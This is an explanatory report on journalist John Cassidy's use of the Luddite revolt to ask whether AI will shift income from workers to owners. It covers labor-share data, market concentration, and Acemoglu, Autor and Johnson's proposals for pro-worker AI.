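# John Cassidy on AI, inequality and who captures the gains

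## Who Cassidy is and what he takes from the Luddites

John Cassidy is a British-American journalist who has written about economics and politics for *The New Yorker* since 1995. Since 2025 he has asked several times whether, if artificial intelligence makes the economy much richer, the new income will go to people who work for a living or to the people and companies that own the machines. He approaches the question as a historian and keeps returning to the revolt of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812.

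Cassidy grew up in Leeds, in the part of northern England where the factory system began, and earned degrees from Oxford, Columbia and New York University. Before joining *The New Yorker*, he was Washington bureau chief and then business editor of *The Sunday Times* of London, and later deputy editor of the *New York Post*, according to WGBH's profile *John Cassidy*. His first book, *Dot.con* (2002), is a history of the internet stock bubble. *How Markets Fail* (2009) is about the economic ideas behind the 2008 financial crisis. *Capitalism and Its Critics*, which is more than 500 pages long, tells the story of industrial capitalism through the people who objected to it. It came out in May 2025, the day after WNYC announced it in *300 Years of Critiquing Capitalism*.

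In *Capitalism Through the Centuries* (Klein, 2026), an interview with the economist Michael Klein, Cassidy called himself "a big defender of Keynesianism", the view, named after John Maynard Keynes, that governments should manage total spending to keep unemployment low. He also conceded that the postwar Keynesian order had its own contradictions, which surfaced in the inflation of the 1970s. He gives ideas less credit for historical change than Keynes did. He thinks material conditions and political movements matter more, and that economists matter mostly in a crisis, when politicians are looking for something new to try.

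Three of Cassidy's magazine pieces bear on AI and income. *How to Survive the A.I. Revolution* appeared in April 2025 and ran in the April 21 print edition as *Luddite Lessons*. "The Dangerous Paradox of A.I. Abundance" followed in January 2026 and "Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?" in March. The March column discusses an essay by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the three direct (*Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?*, 2026). Cassidy also gave a talk in April 2026, "AI & the Crisis of Capitalism", which Alternative Radio lists in its catalogue (*John Cassidy*).

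Four economic terms recur in this report. The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker's labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. The same machine can be both for different people, since a device that ruins a craftsman may create work for the mechanic who maintains it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have suggested AI tools that would help workers, including tools for teachers, electricians' assistants and patent examiners. But Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) reports their worry that business habits and incentives favor substitutes.

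### The revolt and its logic

The Luddites faced one of history's clearest examples of technology replacing workers. Cassidy's 2025 essay opens at Rawfolds Mill in West Yorkshire, early on April 12, 1812, with a crowd of men carrying muskets, hatchets and blacksmiths' hammers. Many of the region's angriest workers were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by raising its surface with teasel heads and trimming it with heavy hand shears. Fathers taught the craft to their sons, but mill owners had begun to replace it with gig mills, which raised the surface with metal rollers, and shearing frames, which Cassidy says needed only one man to turn a crank.

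The trouble had started a year earlier in Nottinghamshire, among stocking knitters who blamed new knitting frames for driving down their pay. It spread to Lancashire and Yorkshire. The owner of Rawfolds, William Cartwright, had prepared for an attack, and two of the attackers died. A couple of weeks later someone shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, and a letter claiming revenge for Rawfolds began "By Order of General Ludd".

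Cassidy's argument, which he gave most fully to Klein in April 2026, depends on what happened before the violence. Skilled textile workers were protected not only by their skill but also by statutes, some dating from the reign of Elizabeth I, that required apprenticeships in their trades and banned certain cheap goods and imports. Cassidy regards these laws as one side of an old social bargain between the nobility and everyone else. Then water power, and later steam, let factory owners produce the same goods at lower cost, which gave them good reason to drop the artisans. At about the same time, the governing class stopped honoring the bargain.

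The workers first petitioned Parliament, presenting themselves as loyal subjects, citing the statutes and asking for them to be enforced. Parliament, which consisted mostly of landowners with a few early industrialists, ignored them on the ground that factory owners could do as they liked with their own property. Most of the petitioners had no vote, and most of the northern factory towns had no member of Parliament. In Cassidy's telling, the workers took up hammers only after the petitions failed. He quotes a Yorkshire cropper who knew that burning factories was wrong but pleaded that "Starvation forces Nature to do that which he would not".

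This sequence is why he titled a chapter of his book "The Logic of the Luddites". The title is meant to provoke readers who, like him, grew up hearing "Luddite" as an insult for someone backward and stupid. The workers had judged correctly that the machines would take away their living, and they had tried the lawful remedy first. The government, then at war with Napoleon, took them for French-style revolutionaries and crushed them. Cassidy thinks the government misread them. He sees the movement as defensive and fundamentally conservative, because its members wanted the state to keep a promise already written into law.

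Cassidy is less consistent about what the Luddites opposed. His 2025 essay denies that they were mindless enemies of technology, and in an earlier interview with Klein, *Capitalism and Its Critics* (Klein 2025), he said they objected only to losing their jobs and livelihoods. Yet in April 2026 he told Klein that from where they stood it was "perfectly logical to oppose technical progress", while allowing that this may not have been the most forward-looking position. The difference matters for AI because someone who objects only to the terms on which a machine is introduced might accept it in exchange for a share of the proceeds, while someone who opposes the machine itself wants it gone. *We should all be Luddites*, a Brookings commentary that applies the croppers' example to present-day technology politics, says they feared the economic effects of the machines and the people who controlled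 them. The journalist Brian Merchant, whose *Blood in the Machine* (2023) Cassidy discusses in the essay, also thinks they opposed the terms. The petitions fit either reading, because a man who asked Parliament to enforce apprenticeship law was defending his position in the trade, and he may or may not have minded the machine once that position was safe.

### Engels' pause

Cassidy accepts the usual reply to the Luddites, that they were wrong in the long run because Britain became far richer as it mechanized and its workers eventually shared in the wealth. He is interested in how long workers had to wait. For roughly the first fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, he told Klein, output per worker rose and wages failed to keep up. Economic historians call this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator. They still argue about whether wages rose a little or not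 at all, but on Cassidy's account they agree that wages lagged behind productivity.

When pay lags output per worker in this way, a larger share of income goes to owners, because the labor share equals average pay divided by output per worker. Suppose workers start with 60 percent of national income. If output per worker grows by 50 percent and pay by 10 percent, the labor share falls to 60 × 1.1 ÷ 1.5, or 44 percent. Workers are a little better off, but owners have received most of the growth.

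Cassidy's figure of fifty years is loose. He dates industrial capitalism from about 1770, so a strict count would end the pause around 1820, two decades before Marx and Engels wrote the works he says it inspired. But even a rough fifty years is long compared with a working life. A cropper who was thirty at the time of Rawfolds would have been nearly sixty when Marx and Engels began to describe an economy in which, as Cassidy puts it, their arguments still rested on some reality. National averages also hide what happened to the people whom the machines hit directly. Cassidy cites parliamentary inquiries, some from the 1830s, whose inspectors visited the handloom weavers' villages and found people close to starvation. Twenty years after the machine-breaking, the fear behind it had come true for the weavers.

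Marx believed capitalism would always produce these conditions. He argued that it would keep a reserve army of the unemployed whose competition for jobs held wages down, so workers' lives would keep getting worse until they revolted. Cassidy told Klein that this theory of immiseration "obviously was mistaken", and he regards its failure as the basic reason Germany, England and France never had the revolution Marx expected. Wages in the industrial countries of western Europe eventually grew in line with productivity.

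He explains separately why wages rose and why the political system survived. Wages rose, he says, because the demand for labor kept growing and workers formed unions. The political system survived for a wider set of reasons. Britain passed a series of Factory Acts to improve working conditions, and some of the earliest came from Tory paternalists who believed that the upper classes owed something to the lower orders. In Germany, Otto von Bismarck, a deep conservative, introduced social insurance to draw support away from a fast-growing socialist party. Laws like these made workers' lives safer and gave them a stake in the existing order, though Cassidy does not say that they raised wages. He places the high point of this development in the decades after 1945, when governments kept unemployment low, which strengthened workers' bargaining power, and paid for schools, health care and housing.

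Cassidy does not say how much of the wage growth came from demand for labor and how much from unions, and the proportion matters a great deal for AI. Nineteenth-century industry destroyed crafts, but it also needed more and more workers. If AI mainly complements workers, demand for labor could grow in a similar way with little help from politics. If it mainly replaces them across many occupations at once, demand may not recover as it did then, and unions would bargain from a weak position, since an employer who can do without workers has less to fear from a strike. Wage growth would then depend mostly on legislation. The recovery Cassidy describes is no assurance of another, because it happened once, with machines that still needed many people to run them. Acemoglu and Johnson ask in *Power and Progress* (2023) whether societies can choose which kind of machines they get.

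### Where the parallel strains

Cassidy does not claim that the Luddites' story will repeat itself. In *How the Right and the Left Converged Against Capitalism*, an interview with Berny Belvedere, he said the Luddite movement "is not the same as the resistance to AI", though he thinks the two plainly have things in common. He points to two large differences.

One difference is the vote. British law shut most people out of elections until 1867, fifty-five years after Rawfolds, whereas the workers whom AI threatens today mostly live in democracies. In December 2025 Cassidy told Klein that he could easily imagine a 2028 presidential candidate campaigning to control AI. By April 2026 he could name the Republican senator Josh Hawley and, on the left, Bernie Sanders as politicians already moving that way. His expectation draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea of the double movement,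 in which attempts to build a free-market society provoke a political reaction.

The vote may matter less than this suggests, and some of the best evidence comes from Cassidy. In *John Cassidy*, an interview with James Surowiecki for *The Yale Review*, he agreed that the United States now lacks a strong labor movement and said that practically all of twentieth-century social democracy had rested on one. He described the national Democratic Party as a collection of ambitious individuals with interest groups behind them. He also observed that the pay of ordinary American workers below the rank of supervisor has grown little since the early 1970s. Those workers could vote throughout that half-century and their wages still stagnated, so the vote alone cannot end an Engels' pause.

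People are angry about AI, and they have outlets for that anger that the croppers lacked. CUNY TV's *The Data Center Revolt* set Cassidy's discussion of the Luddites beside local opposition to data centers, with a report on a woman's arrest at a public comment meeting in Wisconsin. In *Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?* (September 2026), the economist Paul Krugman wrote that he could not think of another technology that had inspired so much hatred across so wide a political spectrum. His subject was President Trump, who still dismissed the dangers as a hoax and opposed regulation.

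The other difference is whose work the technology threatens. Textile machinery replaced skilled manual workers, whereas language models do cognitive work and robots still lag at physical tasks. Cassidy therefore suggested to Klein that electricians, car repairers and care workers, whom he likened to the old artisans, might come through this revolution while cognitive workers end up as the Luddites. He listed law partners, economics professors and journalists among the exposed. This makes a political reaction more likely than it was in 1812, since Cassidy expects a shock that decimated the middle classes to hit the people who vote. But American office workers outside the licensed professions have no law to invoke comparable to the statutes Parliament had passed to protect the croppers.

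Early employment figures only partly fit the cognitive half of this picture. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who matched measures of exposure to AI with records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment fell more for young workers in the more exposed occupations, with no such pattern in the less exposed ones. This is a correlation and could have other causes. If AI is the cause, the first people it has hurt differ from the croppers, who were established craftsmen defending a skill they had spent years acquiring. A graduate who never gets a first job has no workplace to petition from and no craft to defend, which makes a Luddite movement harder to organize.

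It is still unclear how large the shock from AI will be. As of September 2026, Krugman saw little evidence of either massive job losses or soaring productivity. Cassidy says he is not a technologist and calls himself agnostic about the grandest predictions. He expects AI to displace a significant number of workers, but doubts it will do so en masse.

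## Will AI move income from workers to owners and a few large firms?

Even the limited job displacement that Cassidy expects from AI could lower labor's share of income and raise the share that goes to owners. The argument that this will happen rests on four claims: AI can do much of the cognitive work that people now do for pay, employers will use it wherever it costs less than people, income will then move from wages to profits, and a few companies will collect much of the profit.

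Cassidy holds these claims with different degrees of confidence. In April 2026 he told Klein that AI will "certainly" displace workers, but he remains agnostic about the scale. He presents a collapse in labor's share of income only as a thought experiment, in which believers in a technological singularity, where machines overtake human intelligence, are right and the share drops toward 40 or even 30 percent. He is firmer in saying that monopoly has returned to the tech industry, but that claim is about the industry today and does not settle who will profit from AI.

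Replacing workers with machines lowers labor's share of income only if income from the machines grows faster than income from whatever new work appears. A company that replaces ten clerks with software saves ten salaries, but competition may force it to pass the savings on in lower prices, and its customers may spend the difference on things other people make.

### How workers can lose while the economy grows

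Suppose an economy produces 100 and the labor share is 60 percent, so workers earn 60 and owners earn 40. AI then raises output to 120, and the labor share falls to 45 percent. Workers now earn 54, a tenth less than before, and owners earn 66. Workers would break even at a labor share of 50 percent, since half of 120 is 60. At 55 percent, they would earn 66, but owners would still get 14 of the extra 20.

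The same total of 54 could result from a 10 percent pay cut for every worker, or from nine workers in ten keeping their full pay and the tenth earning nothing.

Whether workers would be poorer in Cassidy's thought experiment therefore depends on how fast the economy grows. If workers start with half of national income and their share falls to 40 percent, output must grow by a quarter to keep their total income unchanged. If their share falls to 30 percent, output must grow by two-thirds. At 2 percent a year, that growth would take about eleven and twenty-six years, respectively. A fall to 40 percent over fifteen years would thus leave some room for pay to rise, but the same fall over five years would cut pay unless AI also made the economy grow much faster.

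David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, reached the same conclusion about machinery within a decade of the attack on Rawfolds Mill. Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that workers had nothing to fear from machines, then published a retraction in 1821. He now held that workers' suspicion of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". He had in mind what economists today call capital-biased technological change, which lowers the demand for labor while raising the demand for capital. Ricardo established that wages can fall while GDP rises if the bias is strong enough, but economists still dispute whether this happened in the Britain of his day. By June 2026, Krugman had become somewhat less pessimistic about AI and wages, and more skeptical of the extreme scenarios.

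When income shifts from wages to profits, it largely moves from most households to a few, because few workers own enough shares to get their lost wages back as dividends. US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr gave the latest figures in a November 2026 speech, summarized in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, and the bottom half hold about 2 percent. Even the households between the middle and the top tenth own only 17 percent of publicly traded stock by value.

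### What has already happened to the labor share

Cassidy told Klein that the labor share had fallen from about 65 percent of GDP to below 50 percent over the past twenty years. He called this a shift "from capital to labor", but he misspoke, since his own figures show labor losing. The labor share did fall, but no single official series at the time he spoke showed a drop that large.

His starting point matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor-share series, which stood at 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. But that series had fallen only to 53.8 percent by the third quarter of 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported in January, and to 53.7 percent by the first quarter of 2026. His end point is closer to a different measure, which divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, the total income from production. Greg Ip of the *Wall Street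 Journal* put that figure at 51 percent for the first quarter of 2026, according to the socialist news site WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). Cassidy may have joined the start of one series to the end of the other. His figures imply that labor's share has fallen by more than fifteen percentage points since 2000, but the bureau's series shows a drop of about ten.

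The gross domestic income figure covers the whole economy but counts only employees' pay as labor income, so nothing a self-employed plumber earns is included. The Bureau of Labor Statistics series counts part of the plumber's earnings as pay, on the assumption that proprietors make the same per hour as employees in their sector, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) release. The series leaves out government, nonprofit organizations, farms and the value of owner-occupied housing, and covers businesses that produce about 76 percent of GDP.

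Both measures have fallen further since Cassidy spoke. The bureau's series reached 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since it began in 1947. In the third quarter it was 1.6 percent lower than a year earlier, a drop of just under one percentage point, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). Employee compensation fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reported that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Cassidy's "below 50%" was premature in April but was correct by the autumn on this measure.

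AI probably explains little of this decline. Barr dates its start to 2001, about two decades before language models reached most offices. Part of the drop comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Barr listed three explanations researchers have offered for the rest: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power. GDN Online adds globalization. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom.

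The labor share falls when prices rise faster than labor costs per unit of output, and this caused its steep fall in the spring of 2026. In the second quarter, according to the bureau, hourly pay in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 2.4 percent and output per hour at 1.2 percent, while the price of what businesses produced rose at 7.4 percent. About four-fifths of that quarter's decline would have occurred even if output per hour had not grown. Fortune connected the squeeze on real pay to oil-driven inflation. The record low in the labor share is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to shift income away from workers, though it does mean that AI is arriving when their share is already small.

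### Jobs and wages

Cassidy noticed economists growing more worried in early 2025. In *What's Next for Capitalism*, an interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he told Parramore that a few years earlier they had mostly seen AI as another productive tool that would raise output and wages after some disruption. When he returned to the subject for *The New Yorker*, some prominent economists were focusing on the darker possibility that AI would substitute for human labor instead of complementing it. Many others still expected new jobs to replace the lost ones. Cassidy acknowledged that they might be right and thought it would take ten or twenty years to find out.

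Parramore asked Cassidy about an objection from the economist William Lazonick and other critics of unfettered capitalism, who warn against treating massive job losses from new technology as inevitable. They argue that history shows otherwise and that the prediction has served to discipline labor. Cassidy agreed about the history. Factory work replaced the jobs artisans had lost, and when automation and globalization later eliminated many factory jobs, services grew to roughly 80 percent of the American economy. But he thought the same history could support the opposite conclusion, because if AI mainly affects services, it would displace workers in the sector that took in those displaced last time.

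His reply is partly right. Earlier recoveries depended on a large field of work that the new machines could not yet do, and nobody can confidently name the next one. But "services" is too broad a label for the work AI threatens. It includes nurses, cooks and cleaners, much of whose work is physical, as well as accountants and paralegals, so the exposed part of the economy is well below 80 percent.

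He did not answer the charge about discipline, which matters for his own question. An employee who believes a machine could take over the job next year is less likely to ask for a raise or join a union, whether or not the machine could do the job well. Fear of AI could therefore hold down wages and shift income to owners before AI had replaced anyone. Lazonick's objection counts against forecasts of mass unemployment, but it doesn't show that workers will keep their share of income.

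The 2026 evidence on the number of jobs mostly supports Lazonick. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) found little evidence of economy-wide displacement, citing a working paper on corporate executives and a Federal Reserve study of job postings. He also saw some evidence, from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that AI had made it harder for young workers to enter certain occupations. In November, according to IANS's *US* (2026), he said there had been "relatively little displacement" and that AI was raising demand in some sectors and creating new occupations. But Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) also reports that he warned of signs that AI is replacing labor in some sectors, especially the labor of younger and less experienced workers.

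These findings are consistent if employers are hiring fewer beginners but not laying off many existing workers. In early December, International Business Times noted that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had dropped to their lowest level in decades. Claims track layoffs well, but they would barely reflect the drop in hiring that researchers suspect AI is causing, because a graduate who has never held a job generally cannot file a claim.

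The evidence on wages is less clear. Over the year to mid-2026, output per hour in nonfarm business rose 2.2 percent while real hourly compensation fell 0.1 percent. Many such years in a row would be another Engels' pause, but this was only one year, and inflation was high. Productivity growth is also not yet fast enough to suggest a new industrial revolution. It averaged 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, the same as its average since 1947. Growth was stronger in the third quarter of 2026. Newsroom America reported in *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) that productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent while labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7 percent. Several years like that would look much more like the pattern Cassidy fears, but quarterly figures vary too much for a single one to prove much.

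The best evidence for optimism comes from experiments on particular tasks. In one experiment Barr described, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, and the people who had done worst without it improved most. If that result held across the economy, AI would complement the less skilled and narrow the gaps between workers.

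But an experiment of this kind fixes the amount of work and measures how fast people do it, whereas in a business the amount of work and the number of staff can both change. If each report takes 40 percent less time, sixty people can write what a hundred wrote before. All hundred keep their jobs only if clients want two-thirds more reports. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from a research group that studies AI policy, similarly argues that gains within an occupation can be an unreliable guide to inequality across the whole economy. It predicts that the early gains will go disproportionately to high earners, and says that later, more capable systems could raise the share of income going to owners of capital by automating whole tasks. Usage so far is consistent with the prediction about high earners. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cited, 43 percent of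 workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less.

### Who would collect the profits

Cassidy expects concentration because of the cost structure of technology companies. He told Klein that the old question of monopoly has become massive in an economy with "zero marginal costs and increasing returns to scale". Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer. A company that spends $1 billion writing a program and almost nothing on each copy has an average cost of $100 per customer with ten million customers and $10 with a hundred million. The bigger company can charge less and still make money, so it tends to grow until few rivals are left, and then it has less reason to keep its prices low.

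Cassidy cites Adam Smith in support. He told Parramore that Smith, usually remembered as capitalism's defender, was defending competition, and that *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) attacked the monopolies of the day. Smith's main example was the East India Company, which had held a monopoly of English trade with Asia since 1600. It underpaid Indian producers, who had no other buyer, and profited again in Britain as the only importer. A dominant AI company could likewise gain on both sides, by charging high prices to businesses that depended on its models while those models weakened the bargaining position of the businesses' employees. The comparison is imperfect because the state could end the East India Company's monopoly by revoking its royal charter, while an AI company with a cost advantage would have no charter to revoke.

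AI only partly fits the textbook case of increasing returns. Training a model is an enormous fixed cost, but running it also costs money because every answer uses chips and electricity, and an AI agent that works for hours uses a lot of both. Barr relied on other mechanisms, drawing on a 2025 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra. Data, computing power and better models reinforce one another, which favors companies that already have all three. AI also speeds up the development of the next AI, so a leader could use its best model to extend its lead. Barr described this as one possible future, along with another in which AI becomes a cheap commodity that any small business can afford.

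Spending by the largest technology companies supports the case that AI will concentrate income in a few firms, but it doesn't yet show that their owners are gaining. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would reach $725 billion that year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Few other companies could attempt that. But the building boom has pushed Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), meaning that they spend more on operations and new equipment than they take in. For now, much of the money is going to chipmakers, builders and power suppliers. Shareholders are betting on later profits, which depend on how much the companies can eventually charge.

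Open-weight models limit what large AI companies can charge. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Some customers would pay monopoly prices for a three-month lead, but a slightly older model is often good enough for routine office work. IANS reports that Barr also credited competition among AI companies with keeping access relatively broad. The owners of data centers may be better protected than model developers, since a business that downloads a free model still needs computers to run it and will often rent them from one of the same large companies.

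If competition continues, much of the gain from AI could go to its users through lower prices, and Cassidy's fear of monopoly would be the weakest part of his argument. His fear for wages would still apply, because many of those users are employers, and cheaper AI lowers the wage at which a person still costs less than the machine.

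## Can AI be steered toward helping workers?

How much a cheaper AI hurts a worker depends on whether it does the worker's job or helps with it. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people choose which it does. They write that technology "does not have a preordained direction", in a passage that the economist Joshua Gans quotes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* In their view, technology has increased inequality largely because of what companies and other powerful actors decided to do with it, so whether prosperity is shared depends on who gets to decide.

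They dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that wages follow when output per worker rises. Wages rise when employers compete for more workers, which they do if one more person would add to what the business produces. Automation can raise output per worker without increasing what another worker would add. A warehouse that replaces ninety-nine of its hundred staff with robots has enormous output per worker, but hiring a second person might add nothing. Pay is more likely to rise when technology also creates new tasks for people, though workers still need bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Acemoglu calls technologies "so-so" when they displace people and produce little in return. MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023) gives the example of supermarket self-checkout, which shifts work to customers and wealth to shareholders.

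Factory electrification is one of the book's favorable cases. Electricity let manufacturers install specialized machines, which created work such as welding and punching, and jobs for the engineers and managers who kept reorganizing production. Greater output then created jobs in wholesale and retail. But in Gans's summary of the history, the first four decades of the twentieth century were hardly great for workers. The gains spread widely only after the Second World War, when unions were strong.

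Cassidy also told Belvedere about the postwar Treaty of Detroit, which he described as a bargain in which American carmakers shared productivity growth through higher wages, while the unions let managers run the companies and make the investment decisions. That supports Acemoglu and Johnson's claim about bargaining power but complicates their claim about the direction of technology, because the unions won a share of the gains by leaving the choice of machinery to management.

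### The assumption Cassidy attacks

Cassidy took up the argument in his March 2026 column, "Can A.I. Be Pro-Worker?" It opens with a Wall Street sell-off in which investors, reacting to new AI models and work tools, cut hundreds of billions of dollars from the combined value of companies such as Salesforce, CrowdStrike and Charles Schwab. The selling spread after a little-known firm, Citrini Research, published a "thought exercise" in which white-collar unemployment soars by 2028, consumers cut their spending, and a financial crisis and recession follow.

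He sees two largely unquestioned assumptions behind these price swings. One is that AI will utterly transform the economy, and the other is that nobody can redirect its progress, even though people design it. He calls the second assumption "both terrifying and ahistoric" and cites *Power and Progress* against it.

The sell-off is better evidence for the first assumption than for the second. An investor who sells Salesforce stock must think AI could badly damage the company, but need only think that nobody is likely to redirect AI soon, not that redirecting it is impossible. The second assumption could also be true even if it is terrifying. Cassidy's argument therefore depends on his charge that the assumption is ahistoric, and supporting that charge requires cases in which people did change a technology's course.

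### What counts as pro-worker

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), the essay that the column discusses, is more practical. It defines pro-worker technologies as those that make "human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Expertise here means the know-how a particular task requires, and it commands high pay only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because a guard can learn the job in a few days.

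The economists sort technologies into five types:

| Type | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster electric stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
| New task-creating | Fiber-optic networks need specialist installers | Up | Up |
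| Expertise-leveling | A pulse oximeter lets a technician check blood oxygen without a lab | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down |

Better tools do not always raise pay, because the price of the work can fall. If electricians install twice as much cable per hour but the price per meter drops by 60 percent, an hour's work brings in a fifth less. Only technologies that create new tasks meet the economists' test without qualification. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work did not always go to the people who needed it. After 1980, automation displaced mostly factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required more education.

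One of their real examples is the Electrician's Assistant, a tool from Schneider Electric. A technician enters pictures and details of faulty equipment, and a language model compares them with a large database of past problems and suggests steps to try. It also drafts maintenance reports, which engineers can correct, and has reportedly halved the time reports take. The economists consider the tool pro-worker because it lets people take on harder repairs. But they have no data on its effect on wages, and they acknowledge it could increase competition by letting more people do the work. Faster reports could also allow an employer to manage with fewer engineers.

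The case for tools like this depends partly on AI making mistakes. The economists argue that an automated system must be nearly flawless before it can run unsupervised, whereas an assistant can be useful even if an expert has to catch its mistakes. As AI becomes more reliable, that reason for keeping the expert weakens. In a July 2026 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*, Acemoglu conceded that models had advanced faster than he expected when he wrote his 2024 estimate of AI's effect on productivity, but said the business applications built on them had developed slowly.

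### Assistance or control

Employers can also use the same technology to help workers or to control them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson compare two apps. Empowerment Companion, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, might tell a cleaner which product will remove a grease stain, then use computer vision to check the finished job. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The economists guess that the underlying technology differs little, and they attribute the difference between the apps to the designers' intentions. They don't know whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

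Truck drivers face the same ambiguity. A GPS unit that guides a driver around a traffic jam can also show a dispatcher how long the driver stopped for lunch. Karen Levy of Cornell University told The Open Mind that digital surveillance was transforming truckers' work. She discusses her book on the surveillance of American truckers in Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022).

Surveillance bears on Cassidy's question about income because it can shift money from workers to owners even when no machine replaces them. Companies often pay people well partly to keep them motivated. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers who can monitor workers closely have less need to pay well and can keep more of the profit for the owners.

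### Why companies might build the wrong tools

Managers might not want pro-worker tools even if the tools would make the business more productive. The economists' most specific explanation concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere because the company depends on their knowledge. Suppose such a company produces 100, of which workers receive 70 and owners 30. Automation lowers output to 95, after the cost of the machines, but makes the workers easier to replace and cuts their pay to 55. The owners now get 40, so they gain even though the business is less productive. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive to reduce their dependence on its members.

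Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. Their customers ask for it, the leading companies already know how to sell it, and start-ups build what those companies are likely to buy. The economists also blame the field's ambition to create artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities. A developer who expects to build such machines within a few years has little reason to work on tools for electricians in the meantime.

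These incentives are plausible, but the economists have not measured their combined effect. They call their evidence that companies neglect pro-worker AI anecdotal. In the version for the Brookings Institution, they write that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in such AI, but in the abstract of the working paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

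### Nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions, most of which would change what is profitable to build or buy. Four of them use public money and expertise:

- **Health care and education.** Government pays 43 percent of American health spending and 92 percent of spending on schools. If Medicare paid for more care by nurse practitioners using AI, developers would have a reason to build tools for them.
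- **AI expertise in government.** Agencies need specialists who can set goals for these tools and judge what vendors offer. A central advisory division could help them all.
- **Research grants.** Public funding could pay for research on how people and AI work well together, making such tools cheaper and less risky to develop.
- **Competitive prizes.** Paying for the best result, instead of ordering a product to a fixed specification, would keep rival developers trying different approaches.

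The small scale of the grants is a problem. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development from 2022 to 2024, which the economists consider enough to make a difference. But the four biggest-spending technology companies were due to put more than 200 times that annual amount into capital projects in 2026.

The fifth proposal is to tax labor and automation more equally. The economists say the American tax code burdens companies that hire people much more than those that invest in algorithms. Suppose a job costs $100 if a person does it and $110 if software does. With a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on software, the person costs $125 and the software $115.50, so the employer automates even though the person was cheaper before tax. Equal rates would remove that distortion without penalizing automation that saves money.

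The sixth, antitrust enforcement, would address the monopoly power that worries Cassidy. Stricter scrutiny of mergers and predatory pricing could also give start-ups an alternative to selling themselves or their products to a dominant company, and so more freedom to build something different. The seventh would give workers a voice, through unions and other groups, in how employers use AI. It could include safety rules that limit intrusive monitoring, which would make AI less attractive as a way to control workers.

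The last two concern who owns expertise and who may use it. Companies increasingly train AI on recordings of their own employees' work, so experts in effect train their replacements. Legal rights over that expertise would let workers refuse or demand payment, which would raise the cost of automating their work. Looser occupational licensing would let nurse practitioners or paralegals use AI to do work now reserved for doctors or lawyers, creating a market for tools that help them. Looser licensing would also weaken the kind of protection that the Luddites petitioned Parliament to enforce.

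Cassidy's own program is much less specific. In May 2025 he told Surowiecki that the left needs a new social bargain, a global version of the postwar one between business, labor and government. In April 2026, a month after his column, he told Klein that capitalism could survive a collapse in labor's share of income in a "much more socialized, regulated and taxed form". He named a basic income and some form of public ownership as options. Both share out income after the technology has produced it, so this kind of capitalism could work without steering AI.

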